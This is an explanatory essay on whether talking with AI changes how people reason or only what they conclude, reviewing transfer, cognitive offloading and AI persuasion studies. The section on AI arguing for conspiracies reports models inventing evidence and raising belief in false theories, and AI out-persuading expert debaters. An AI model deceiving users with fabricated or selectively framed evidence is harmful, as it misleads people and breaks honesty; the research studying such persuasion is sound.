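# Does conversing with AI change how people reason, or only what they conclude?

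## What would count as a change in reasoning

People who talk with an AI chatbot often change their minds, and they often answer questions better while the chatbot is helping them. Psychologists, education researchers and computer scientists have measured both effects. It is harder to determine what happens afterwards, when people have to judge something else alone. They may have learned a method that works on new problems, or they may have relied on the chatbot instead of reasoning for themselves and be worse off without it. They may also have changed only one belief.

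Better answers during a conversation with AI don't show that a person's reasoning has changed, because the person and the machine produce those answers together. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) distinguish effects *with* a technology, which occur while people work in partnership with it, from effects *of* a technology, which remain in people's minds when they work away from it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* illustrates the difference with a pianist who keeps better time while a metronome ticks but might not once it stops.

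### Four things that may change

A person reads that coffee drinkers live longer and concludes that coffee lengthens life. A chatbot points out that coffee drinkers may have been richer or healthier to begin with, so coffee may not be the cause.

The person may now stop believing the claim about coffee. This is a change in conclusion, and it can happen without any reasoning. Some people will defer to the computer, dropping the claim because it told them to, without weighing what it said.

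The person may also be able to give reasons for the new view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* traces the modern educational ideal to the philosopher John Dewey, who in 1910 described reflective thinking as considering a belief "in the light of the grounds that support it". Stating the grounds goes beyond holding the conclusion, but people can recite a reason just as they recite an answer. Little and Bjork (2026), in *A Special Issue Introduction*, describe research in which children learned that some animals hide by mimicry. How well the children could apply the rule to a new case depended on how far they understood why it worked, rather than just memorising it. So a person's good explanation of the coffee case is weak evidence of how they will reason about the next one.

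Reasoning skill shows up in that next case. A week later, the same person reads that children who eat breakfast get better marks, a topic the chatbot never mentioned, and notices unprompted that families who serve breakfast may differ in other ways.

A change in reasoning could also be a change in disposition, meaning a person's habits of thought, which Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, separate from cognitive capacity. Their examples include collecting information before making up one's mind, seeking other points of view, and matching the strength of an opinion to the strength of the evidence. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* argues that people who are unwilling to think analytically will not fully use the ability they have, and that people who lack the ability gain nothing from extra effort. A chatbot user could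 therefore learn to find flaws in an argument when a researcher asks for them, but never look for them at home.

Dispositions are also the hardest of these to measure. Researchers mostly use questionnaires, with items such as "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs". Stanovich and Toplak, who helped build the best-known scale of this kind, acknowledge its problems. A respondent can agree with that item while thinking of a belief about supermarkets rather than one about politics or God. Scores on such scales predict performance on many reasoning tasks, but not whether people avoid favouring their own side when they weigh evidence, which is nearly what the scales are meant to measure. A higher score after a week with a chatbot would therefore be weak evidence of a new habit. Behaviour is better evidence. Christoph Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic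 Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes counting the searches people run, the sources they open and how often they abandon a difficult case. He warns that time spent on a task does not by itself show that anyone was thinking.

### Performance during practice is a poor guide to learning

Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, review decades of experiments on the difference between learning and performance. They define performance as the temporary changes in behaviour or knowledge that can be observed during practice or straight after it, and learning as the relatively permanent changes that support later use. In a fair number of the experiments, conditions that led to better performance led to less learning.

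In one experiment, people practised following a moving target with a joystick, some with another person physically guiding their movements. The guided group did better in training and on the first tests, but the unguided group did better six weeks later. In another experiment, students learned to find the volumes of four kinds of solid. They solved more practice problems when the problems came in blocks of one kind, but students who had practised with the kinds mixed together did better a week later. A third experiment compared people who studied a list repeatedly with people who repeatedly tested themselves on it. After five minutes, the repeated studiers recalled 50% and the self-testers 28%. After two days, the repeated studiers recalled 23% and the self-testers 25%.

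People can also learn more than their performance during training shows. Soderstrom and Bjork describe trainees on a ladder-climbing task who had little rest and so climbed fewer rungs during training than a well-rested group. Tiredness had hidden what they were learning, and on a later test they had caught up.

The guiding hand on the joystick is only an analogy for a chatbot that supplies answers, because these studies used motor and memory tasks. Harder practice is also not always better, and Little and Bjork note that mixing different kinds of material helps in some conditions and hurts in others. But with chatbots too, researchers must test people later and without the support to find out what they have learned.

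Learners' own reports are not a reliable measure of learning. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93% of undergraduates judged cramming more effective than spaced study, although a century of evidence shows the opposite.

### The unaided test, retention and transfer

An unaided test is one that people take after researchers have withdrawn the AI, on items the AI did not help with. If people still had the AI, their scores would partly reflect its help, and if it had already helped them with the same items, they might remember the answers.

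Researchers need to define "unaided" in each study. Trattner points out that a test with ordinary web search measures different abilities from a test with no resources, even though both exclude the AI. In online studies, participants may also secretly open another chatbot.

Retention is how much of an effect remains after days, weeks or months. Trattner suggests a gap of 7 to 14 days before testing as a starting point, and adds that a one-week test cannot establish effects that last for months. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) uses "carry over" instead of "learning" to describe gains, because its follow-up came immediately after the task and did not require solving a new problem with the same skills.

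Transfer means applying what one has learned to something new. In near transfer, the new cases are similar to the old ones. In *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy*, for instance, students met new patients with new stories who needed the same treatments as the patients in their practice cases. In far transfer, the subject or setting is different. For the coffee drinker, evaluating the breakfast claim is fairly near transfer. It is farther transfer to evaluate a company's boast that employees who took its training course sell more, although the flaw is the same.

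Far transfer is difficult because people must recognise a principle they have already learned in a problem that looks different. Little and Bjork describe a famous experiment in which people read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small forces along many roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays. The solution was to aim weak rays from many directions, but most people didn't see the connection. Reading several different stories with the same solution helped them see it.

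Researchers have long disagreed about how often far transfer happens. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* cites meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) in which music lessons and memory training had close to no effect on general ability or school achievement when the comparison group also had an activity to do. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue that the two sides were often comparing different things. They list nine dimensions on which a test can differ from the training, including subject, place, time elapsed, purpose and social setting, and they consider a single effect size for far transfer misguided. By their account, many AI experiments test transfer over a shorter distance than the change of topic suggests. If people judge claims about health with a chatbot and then judge claims about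 crime on the same website, in the same format and knowing that it is a test, only the subject has changed much.

### The basic estimate, with invented numbers

The quantity of interest is the change in unaided accuracy on new items in the group that used the AI, minus the same change in a control group that did not:

effect = (AI group after − AI group before) − (control group after − control group before)

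Suppose an experiment randomly assigns 200 adults to two groups of 100. Everyone first judges 20 health claims alone, half of them true, and both groups get 60% right. The AI group then discusses those claims with a chatbot, and its accuracy on them rises to 82%. The control group spends the same time going over the claims without an AI. A month later, the AI group judges the original claims again, this time alone, and gets 79% right, keeping 19 of the 22 percentage points it gained.

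Everyone also judges 20 new claims that month, again alone. The AI group gets 63% right and the control group 62%. The estimated effect is (63 − 60) − (62 − 60), or one percentage point. The AI group durably changed its conclusions about the original 20 claims but, as far as anyone can tell, did not get better at judging others.

Different results on the new claims would tell different stories:

| Invented outcome | AI group | Control group | Effect in points |
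|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions changed, skill did not | 60% → 63% | 60% → 62% | +1 |
| Skill gain | 60% → 71% | 60% → 62% | +9 |
| Dependence, with a fall in accuracy | 60% → 55% | 60% → 62% | −7 |
| Dependence, through missed practice | 60% → 60% | 60% → 67% | −7 |

The two cases of dependence have the same estimate because in both, the AI users do worse than they would have if they had never used it. But in the case of missed practice, nobody has lost any skill. The control group improved by working through the claims, and the AI group skipped that work. Only the fall from 60% to 55% could be deskilling, and that assumes the two sets of claims were equally hard.

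The drop that people notice when the AI disappears is different from all of these figures. If the researchers gave the chatbot back for a random half of the new claims, people might get 82% right with it and 63% without. Trattner calls this difference the Tool-Removal Cost, and stresses that despite the name it measures what the tool contributes at that moment, not lost skill or dependence. People also do sums faster with a calculator than without one, and that difference alone doesn't show that their arithmetic has got worse.

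### What the control group is for

Without a control group, the rise from 60% to 71% would look like an 11-point gain from using AI. Two of those points came from practice, since the control group gained them too. That share can be much larger. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students without AI improved by about four times as much as AI added beyond that. Harder items or fatigue can have the opposite effect, making a group that has learned something appear not to have improved. If both groups take the same tests on the same schedule, subtracting the control group's change from the AI group's largely cancels these effects.

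Dropout is harder to cancel out. Suppose nobody in the AI group learned anything, and all 100 people would average 60% on the later test. Twenty of them, who would have scored 45%, do not return because they dislike judging claims alone. The remaining 80 average about 64%, so the group seems to have gained four points. Trattner therefore asks researchers to report how many people returned in each group and to check how the result would change under different assumptions about those who did not.

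The choice of control group also determines which question the experiment answers. Trattner gives an invented case in which later accuracy is 70% after practice with AI, 70% after practice without it and 60% after an unrelated activity. It would be accurate to report either that AI added nothing over ordinary practice or that it added ten percentage points over no practice.

### Intervals and effect sizes

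A one-point effect from 200 people is an estimate, and another 200 people would have produced a somewhat different one. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. If individual changes in the invented experiment have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) of 15 points, the interval around the one-point effect runs from about −3 to +5. The interval around the nine-point skill gain runs from about +5 to +13, which is well above zero.

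With only 30 people per group, the one-point estimate would have an interval from roughly −7 to +9. Reporting this as "no effect" would be a mistake, because the interval includes both a useful gain and real harm. Trattner argues that researchers who want to claim there is practically no difference should decide beforehand how small a difference they would ignore, then show that the interval fits inside that margin. Adding more people would not remove the uncertainty that comes from using a small sample of 20 claims, which a proper interval also takes into account.

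Studies use different tests, so to compare results, researchers often divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation (SD) of the scores. This gives an effect size, usually written *d* or *g*, or given in SD. If scores in the invented experiment have a standard deviation of 12 points, the nine-point skill gain is 0.75 SD, and the average AI user would outscore about 77% of the control group.

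Effect sizes are easy to compare even when they measure different things. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, discuss a meta-analysis of 69 studies that put the effect of ChatGPT and similar tools on students' academic performance at *g* = 0.7. They think this figure probably reflects immediate success on tasks rather than learning. In the invented experiment, accuracy rose by 22 points, or 1.8 SD, while the chatbot was helping, but the effect on new claims a month later was 0.08 SD.

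## Why conversation might train reasoning, and why it might replace it

Two groups of theories suggest how people might do on an unaided test after talking with an AI. In the first, people learn to reason by arguing with others, so a conversation is practice. In the second, people stop doing mental work once a tool will do it for them, so a conversation can leave them with less practice. Most of the evidence for both comes from people arguing with each other or using aids as simple as a pen.

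### Reasoning as argument

Mercier and Sperber (2011) propose in *Why do humans reason?* that reasoning evolved mainly for argument. People depend on what others tell them, and others sometimes mislead them. A listener can protect herself by believing only people she trusts, but she would then reject a lot of true information. Arguments help because the speaker shows how a claim follows from things the listener already accepts, and the listener can check whether it does.

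The theory also explains why people reasoning alone mostly collect support for what they already think. Someone trying to convince others has little use for evidence against her own case. People are much better at finding flaws in other people's arguments. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to reason best when they argue with someone who disagrees. They expect discussion among people who already agree to strengthen the shared opinion, whether or not it is right.

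Their most striking evidence comes from a puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many pick E and 4, but the answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. About 10% of people solve the puzzle alone, but groups reach about 80%. In the transcripts, most people changed their minds only once someone had thoroughly convinced them that their first answer was wrong, so they don't seem to have just deferred to the cleverest member.

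In a commentary printed with the article, Khlentzos and Stevenson suggest instead that groups do well because their members hear more hypotheses, with reasons for each, and all want the correct solution. If so, groups would be useful whether or not reasoning evolved for argument.

On either explanation, people reach the 80% while working with a group, so it does not show how well they can reason afterwards. In the usual design, people work alone again at the end, but on the same problems, which does not test whether they reason better on new ones. On a strict reading, the argumentative theory predicts that people reason well during an argument and return to one-sided reasoning once it is over.

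The psychologist Deanna Kuhn, who studies how young people learn to argue, objected to this in another commentary on Mercier and Sperber's article. She wrote that sustained practice in argument gives young people more than a "temporary 'contextual effect'". If she is right, conversation can change reasoning skill.

### Learning to argue by arguing

When a pupil writes an essay alone, nobody objects to her arguments, so she can string together reasonable points and avoid anything difficult. Kuhn's method gives her an opponent, in the hope that she will eventually raise the objections herself.

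Kuhn and Crowell (2011), in *Dialogic Argumentation as a Vehicle for Developing Young Adolescents' Thinking*, tested the method over three years in an American middle school. Two classes debated social issues twice a week, covering four topics a year. Pupils who agreed on an issue worked in pairs and argued by online chat against pairs who took the opposing side. A third class spent the same hours in teacher-led discussion and wrote about 14 essays a year, while the debaters wrote four.

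At the end, both groups wrote about whether doctors and relatives may help incurably ill people to die, a topic neither had studied. Among the debaters, 73% criticised the opposing position at least once, compared with 29% of the comparison class. Criticising it once is a modest standard, but the comparison class had come no closer to meeting it after three years of writing essays. On a different topic that both groups wrote about every year, 35% of each group met the standard at the start, and 79% of the debaters and 29% of the comparison class met it at the end.

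There was only one comparison class, so some of the difference could come from that class or its teacher. Kuhn and Crowell found a similar gap, 73% to 38%, among the next year's pupils after two years, which makes that explanation less likely. However, the gains became clear only in the second year, and the full programme took roughly 130 hours of lessons.

It also seems to matter whether the other person disagrees. Iordanou and Kuhn (2019), in *Contemplating the Opposition*, gave 131 pupils the same facts about gas and solar power. Some classes discussed the topic with pupils on the other side, and others only with pupils on their own side. All the pupils also wrote essays before and after about banning cigarette sales, which they never discussed. Evidence-based points per essay rose from 1.5 to 4.4 among pupils who had faced opponents, and from 1.4 to 2.7 among the others.

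The pupils improved mostly at backing up claims. Only 18% of those who had faced opponents used evidence against the other side of the cigarette question, compared with 5% of the rest. Among the 44 pupils who continued for a second year, the figures were 32% and 5%. Pupils began using evidence on a new topic fairly quickly, but only a minority came to answer the other side there, and they did so slowly.

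### A human benchmark: nine sessions in Cyprus

*Developing argumentation skills for democratic citizenship* (Iordanou, Fotiou and Zembylas, 2026) is a more recent study and a useful benchmark for chatbots, since it took only about six hours of class time and tested pupils on both a taught topic and a distant one. The pupils were 112 sixth graders, aged 11 and 12, in three Cypriot schools. The distant topic was a painful one in Cyprus. After the island's division in 1974, people from Turkey settled in the north, some of them in houses that Greek Cypriots had owned. The pupils, most of them Greek Cypriots, had to say whether the settlers should stay in those houses or move.

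| Session (40 minutes) | What the pupils did |
|---|---|
| Before | Wrote an essay on the taught topic and another on the settlers |
| 1–4 | Joined a partner who agreed with them and argued by instant message with a different opposing pair each time, using fact cards; from session 2, also wrote down better counterarguments and rebuttals |
| 5 | Prepared for a debate in teams of five or six, with an adult coach |
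| 6 | Debated the other side by instant message |
| 7 | Went through a map of the debate with the researchers, who gave points for using evidence and for answering the other side |
| 8 | Wrote a second essay on the taught topic, and another argument on the settlers to introduce the next session |
| 9 | Argued about the settlers in two 20-minute dialogues, with four new fact cards |
| After | Wrote a final essay on the settlers |

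The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of two topics. Four classes debated what should happen to people whose parents had brought them to the United States illegally as children, a question that resembles the one about the settlers. Three classes debated whether healthy people can drink soda in moderation, which is almost unrelated to the settlers question. All seven classes received the training, and each group served as the comparison for the other.

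Both groups improved on their taught topics. On the settlers topic, the share of pupils who mentioned both positions rose from 20% to 58%, and the soda classes gained about as much as the immigration classes. Iordanou and colleagues interpret this as far transfer. They think the pupils learned to appreciate why evidence and the other side's view matter, and applied this to a new subject.

The evidence for this is weaker than the rise from 20% to 58% suggests. In the researchers' model, which adjusts for differences between classes, the rise was 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 33. The essays also got longer, making about five points instead of two and a half, while the share of points that used evidence stayed at about 84%. In one important change, the share of points attacking the opposing position doubled from 9% to 18%. But no pupil used evidence against their own position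 on the settlers, before or after.

The larger problem is that in session 9, before writing their final essay, the pupils spent 40 minutes hearing classmates defend the opposite view of the settlers and read four cards of facts about them. They could have repeated what they heard. The arguments they wrote in session 8, before any of this, would have made a cleaner test, but the paper compares only the first essay with the last. Iordanou and colleagues acknowledge that they needed a control group that did not argue about the settlers.

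There was also no untrained group to show how much the pupils would have improved anyway. The soda classes rule out the explanation that pupils reused their arguments about American immigration, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from six hours of training, one lesson on the settlers, or writing the same essay twice. The pupils also wrote the final essay soon after the last dialogue, so it is unknown whether the improvement lasted.

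### Letting a tool do the mental work

People often use an action or an object to reduce the mental work a task requires, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. Writing a shopping list and following a satnav are both examples. Offloading usually helps at the time, but its later effects on people are less certain.

People offload more mental work when offloading is easy. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) had 172 people copy patterns, which they could look back at instead of memorising. When the researchers made looking back harder, participants did it less, and they copied less well but did better on a surprise memory test. Asking a chatbot takes only a few seconds of typing, so this result suggests that people would ask often and remember little.

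Memory research gives a reason for the second part. People remember a word better if they produce it from a clue, such as "the opposite of hot, starting with c", than if they read it. Psychologists call this the generation effect. Like the self-testing and mixed practice described earlier, it is an example of what Robert Bjork calls desirable difficulties, which make practice harder but improve later performance. But a difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it. Someone who has no idea where to start on a problem will not learn much from working on it alone, and a hint from a chatbot may make practice possible.

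Recalling a word is very different from judging an argument. Planning a route is somewhat closer. In *Get the unbalance right*, Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026) asked 137 students to find the shortest route through eight places on a map while obeying two rules about the order. Some practised with a pen for marking the map, and others without one. Everyone then did some maps with the pen and some without.

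Students who had practised with the pen took about 70 seconds longer per map when they lost it, while those who had practised without it saved only about 30 seconds when they got it. Florean and colleagues think the pen changed how people solved the problem. When the places are marked, people can almost see a good route. Without marks, they must remember the places and plan piece by piece, which is hard to switch to after using the easier method. Students with strong spatial memory did not show this asymmetry.

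Measuring dependence requires comparing the two kinds of training when nobody has the pen. Going by the averages Florean and colleagues report, students trained with the pen then took about 235 seconds per map, and students trained without it took about 207. The pen-trained students' routes were also slightly worse, at 17% longer than the best route, compared with 15% for the other group. Nobody loses an ability in one session, so this is probably dependence caused by missed practice and made worse by a method that no longer worked.

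A person who lists places with a pen still has to plan the route between them, but a chatbot can plan the route too. The offloading theory should therefore specify which part of the work the tool does. A student who lets software do the arithmetic may have more attention left for deciding whether the statistics support the conclusion. If the software also draws the conclusion, she practises neither the arithmetic nor the judgement.

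The evidence for lasting harm is weaker. Florean and colleagues note that researchers have not always replicated earlier findings that people remember less of what they save on a computer, or overrate their own knowledge after using a search engine. They call concerns about long-term losses "mainly speculative". Records of heavy users may not show whether offloading causes harm, because people choose how much to offload. *Offloading items from memory* reviews experiments in which people with poorer memories, or less confidence in their memories, offloaded more, so weak skills can be the reason people rely on a tool rather than the result.

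### When deferring makes sense

Philosophers who study testimony, meaning what people learn from being told, have pointed out that relying on others can be rational, though this section has so far treated reliance on a tool as a drawback. John Hardwig argued in the 1980s that a person sometimes has better grounds for a belief if she does not try to work it out for herself. His examples included physicists who co-author papers with dozens of colleagues and could not check most of the work. They would know far less if they insisted on checking it.

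An example with invented numbers shows how strong this argument is. Suppose an AI correctly answers 95% of yes-or-no questions of some kind, a person correctly answers 60%, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on about 41. The AI will be right on 38 of those (0.95 × 0.40) and the person on three (0.05 × 0.60). If she cannot tell which three, she should accept the AI's answer every time.

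She then has 95 correct answers and may understand none of them. The philosopher Alison Hills has argued that understanding why something is true involves abilities such as explaining the reason in your own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case where the reasons are slightly different. Someone who has only been told the answer can know it without having these abilities. Hills was writing about moral questions, but the second ability is close to what a test of near transfer measures. If the person in the example takes such a test alone, she will presumably still score about 60%.

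Deferring to a source without understanding its reasoning often doesn't matter. People who trust a weather forecast just want to know whether to bring an umbrella, and they soon find out whether the forecast was right. A patient may reasonably feel the same about a drug interaction. Deference becomes a loss when the person's goal is to understand, as a student's is, or when they will later have to manage without the source.

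It is also a loss for anyone whose job is to catch the source's mistakes. In the example, the AI is wrong five times in 100, and a checker who always defers catches none of those errors. She needs to recognise bad reasons, which takes practice, and a reliable machine gives her little reason to practise. This is one of the problems that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation.

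People can also mix deferring with reasoning. Mercier and Sperber distinguish accepting a claim because one trusts its source from accepting it because one sees that it follows from other things one believes. A chatbot that gives its reasons makes the second possible, but a user may take those reasons on trust too.

### What to expect from different kinds of AI

An AI that only gives answers doesn't engage users in argument, so neither Kuhn's account nor Mercier and Sperber's would give much reason to expect users to reason better afterwards. Users may remember the answers and do well on the same questions later. But the offloading account predicts that they will do worse on new questions than people who spent the time working alone, if working alone was useful practice. If the problems were too hard for anyone to learn from, the two groups should do about equally well.

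A user talking with a persuading AI has to judge its arguments, and Mercier and Sperber think people are already fairly good at that when they care about the outcome. In an experiment they cite, researchers gave students arguments for a new compulsory exam, and strong arguments influenced the students who would have to take it much more than weak arguments did. So a persuading AI with good arguments should change users' conclusions, often for good reasons. It should do less for their reasoning skill, because the AI produces the arguments. Opfer and Sloutsky, also commenting on Mercier and Sperber, cite evidence that watching a more proficient reasoner does little to improve people's own arguing. Ten minutes is also very short compared with the six hours in Cyprus or the 130 in Kuhn and Crowell's school. The offloading account doesn't predict much harm here either, because few people would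 have spent those ten minutes examining their beliefs on their own.

If the user argues back, the conversation starts to resemble Kuhn's training, with two differences that could matter. First, a chatbot can defend a view without holding it, whereas the pupils in Iordanou and Kuhn's study faced classmates who meant what they said. Iordanou and colleagues suggest testing whether an AI opponent works as well. Second, few people can match a current chatbot in debate. In *ArguAgent*, Kleiman, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a system that puts pupils of similar skill into discussion groups, because weaker pupils tend to defer or drop out when the gap is wide.

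Both accounts suggest that an AI is most likely to train reasoning when it asks questions, as Socratic chatbots do, because the user has to produce the reasons. This works only if the user answers the questions herself, and she could get answers from another chatbot in seconds. Even a diligent user may be offloading the decision about what to ask. She could become good at answering "what would count against this?" and never think to ask it herself. In Cyprus, worksheets prompted pupils to consider how well they had answered the other side, but the pupils wrote their final essays without the worksheets. A test of whether a questioning AI trains reasoning likewise has to measure how users reason without its questions.

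## Persuasion experiments: how far beliefs move, why, and for how long

Persuasion experiments measure changes in conclusions. Researchers ask people how strongly they believe a claim or support a policy, have them talk with an AI that argues about it, and then ask again. The difference shows how far the AI's arguments moved them. Researchers can also vary what the AI does to find out which part of the conversation moves people, and so whether they are weighing reasons or taking them on trust.

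### The debunking dialogue

In a debunking dialogue, an AI argues against a false belief that a person holds, using the person's own stated reasons. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, introduced the method for conspiracy theories, which have a reputation for resisting evidence. It works like this:

1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory they find credible and says why.
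2. They write down the evidence, events or experiences that support it for them.
3. An AI condenses their answers into one statement. The participant rates how sure they are that it is true, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
4. A chatbot that has seen these answers argues against the theory over three rounds, and the participant replies. If someone thinks the moon landing was fake because the flag seems to wave, the chatbot might explain that the flag had a rod along its top edge.
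5. The participant rates the same statement again.

A control group talks with the AI about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's checked claims true and none false.

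*Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 the researchers posted a corrected version, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Its main analyses include 2,044 believers, and belief still falls by about 20% and stays down for two months. Newer experiments have also found the immediate effect, so the evidence for it no longer depends on the original data.

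### What the AI has to supply

The dialogue may work because people defer to a machine that seems neutral, warm to a polite conversation partner, give in to the amount of text, or find the arguments convincing. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to separate these explanations in two experiments with 2,193 American adults, changing one feature of the dialogue at a time.

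| Version | What was different | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Standard dialogue | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Inform only | The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | The AI wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| Open aim | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Debate | Researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
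| General statement | The statement that participants rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| Early rating | Participants gave their first rating before listing their evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | The AI had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| Standard dialogue | Nothing | 14.6 |
| Single message | Participants read one tailored message and could not reply | 11.8 |
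| Unrelated conversation | The AI did not discuss the theory | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only the version without facts did clearly worse than the standard dialogue. In that version, the AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. For example, it might ask someone who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think about the victims. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

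Other evidence from the same experiment supports this explanation. Belief fell further when the AI's first message contained more evidence and rebuttal, but more rapport-building was not associated with a larger drop. When asked what had persuaded them, most participants whose beliefs had changed mentioned facts and logic.

The other features may still matter a little. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, which is more than half of the standard effect. An appearance of neutrality could add two or three points without being detected. The "no facts" instruction also removed evidence, sources and reasoning together, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

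Deference to machines seems to explain only a small part of the effect. In data pooled from three experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, by about two points for each step on a seven-point trust scale. But even people with fairly low trust moved 10.7 points more than the control group. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found similar reductions when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots reduce these beliefs despite people seeing them as AI.

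Tailoring the argument to a person's values doesn't seem to add much either. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. An AI that fact-checked the claims and appealed to each person's values did about as well as one that fact-checked them and tailored only the information.

### Does the conversation itself matter?

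The single message had an estimated 79% of the standard dialogue's effect, with a 95% interval from 58% to 101%. The people who received it wrote down their reasons, read one reply and rated their belief again. They could not object and get an answer, the kind of exchange that Mercier and Sperber think makes argument useful. The control group also wrote down their reasons but hardly changed their beliefs, so writing alone was not enough.

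Political experiments have found a larger advantage for conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults of positions on 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%.

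The two results are less contradictory than they look. A 200-word message has room for only a few facts, while the standard dialogue in the first *Just the Facts* experiment contained about 1,200 words from the AI. In the political experiments, people changed their views more when the AI made more factual claims, while giving the AI information about the person added less than half a percentage point to the effect. So conversation may have been more persuasive largely because it delivered more evidence.

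*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) compared an AI dialogue with a textbook-style passage of similar length. The 375 participants believed myths about psychology, such as that people use only 10% of their brains. Immediately afterwards, belief was about ten points lower in the dialogue group than in the passage group. Two months later the gap was eight points and no longer statistically significant. The passage was the same for everyone with a given myth and addressed it only indirectly, so the study did not isolate the effect of conversation.

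Conversation probably adds something, but people can change their conclusions considerably without it. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory after reading one good message has had almost none of the practice in arguing that Kuhn and Crowell's pupils had. *Just the Facts* compared only how the message and the dialogue affected belief, so a dialogue could still be better training in reasoning.

### When the AI argues for the conspiracy

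If people change their minds because they weigh evidence well, false or misleading evidence should move them less than good evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each person chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. A fact-checking system rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

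In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. Ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects in the second experiment, lowering belief by 12.9 points and raising it by 11.9. One participant's confidence that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

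People also liked the misleading AI better. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments 4.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.8 for the AI that argued against the theory. They said it told them more that was new to them, and their trust in AI rose more.

The third experiment added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The AI still lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against the theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when it argued in favour. Part of the reason is that in about 15% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to promote the theory, it made no real attempt to, and often ended up arguing against it once it began to lay out accurate information. Those conversations lowered belief by 14 points.

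When the AI did try to promote the theory truthfully, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. It could still choose suggestive facts and omit the context that made them harmless. Even without the truth instruction, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points. Telling an AI to be truthful therefore helps, but it can still lead people to a false conclusion using mostly true statements.

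The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points when told to. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points. Where truth had an advantage in changing average belief, it came mainly from what the AI would or wouldn't say, not from people recognizing falsehoods.

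In one respect, the AI was more persuasive when it argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. The researchers found this pattern only after looking at the data, but it may mean that people need better reasons to abandon an idea than to become somewhat more open to it.

### Responding to evidence is different from evaluating it

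People in these experiments respond to evidence, since the debunking dialogue loses most of its effect without it. But to evaluate evidence, a person also has to ask whether a claim would support the conclusion if it were true, whether it is true, and whether something important is missing.

Suppose an AI says that fires heated the steel in the World Trade Center to 1,000°C. A reader can see why this matters, because steel weakened by heat would help explain the collapse without explosives. But the reader probably can't tell whether the figure is right, or whether it applies to enough of the steel. An AI arguing for the conspiracy theory can supply a false figure that is equally relevant and looks much the same to a non-expert.

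*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders on British policy issues. Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 percentage points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and it stayed ahead after they received coaching. An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), had found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans across seven studies.

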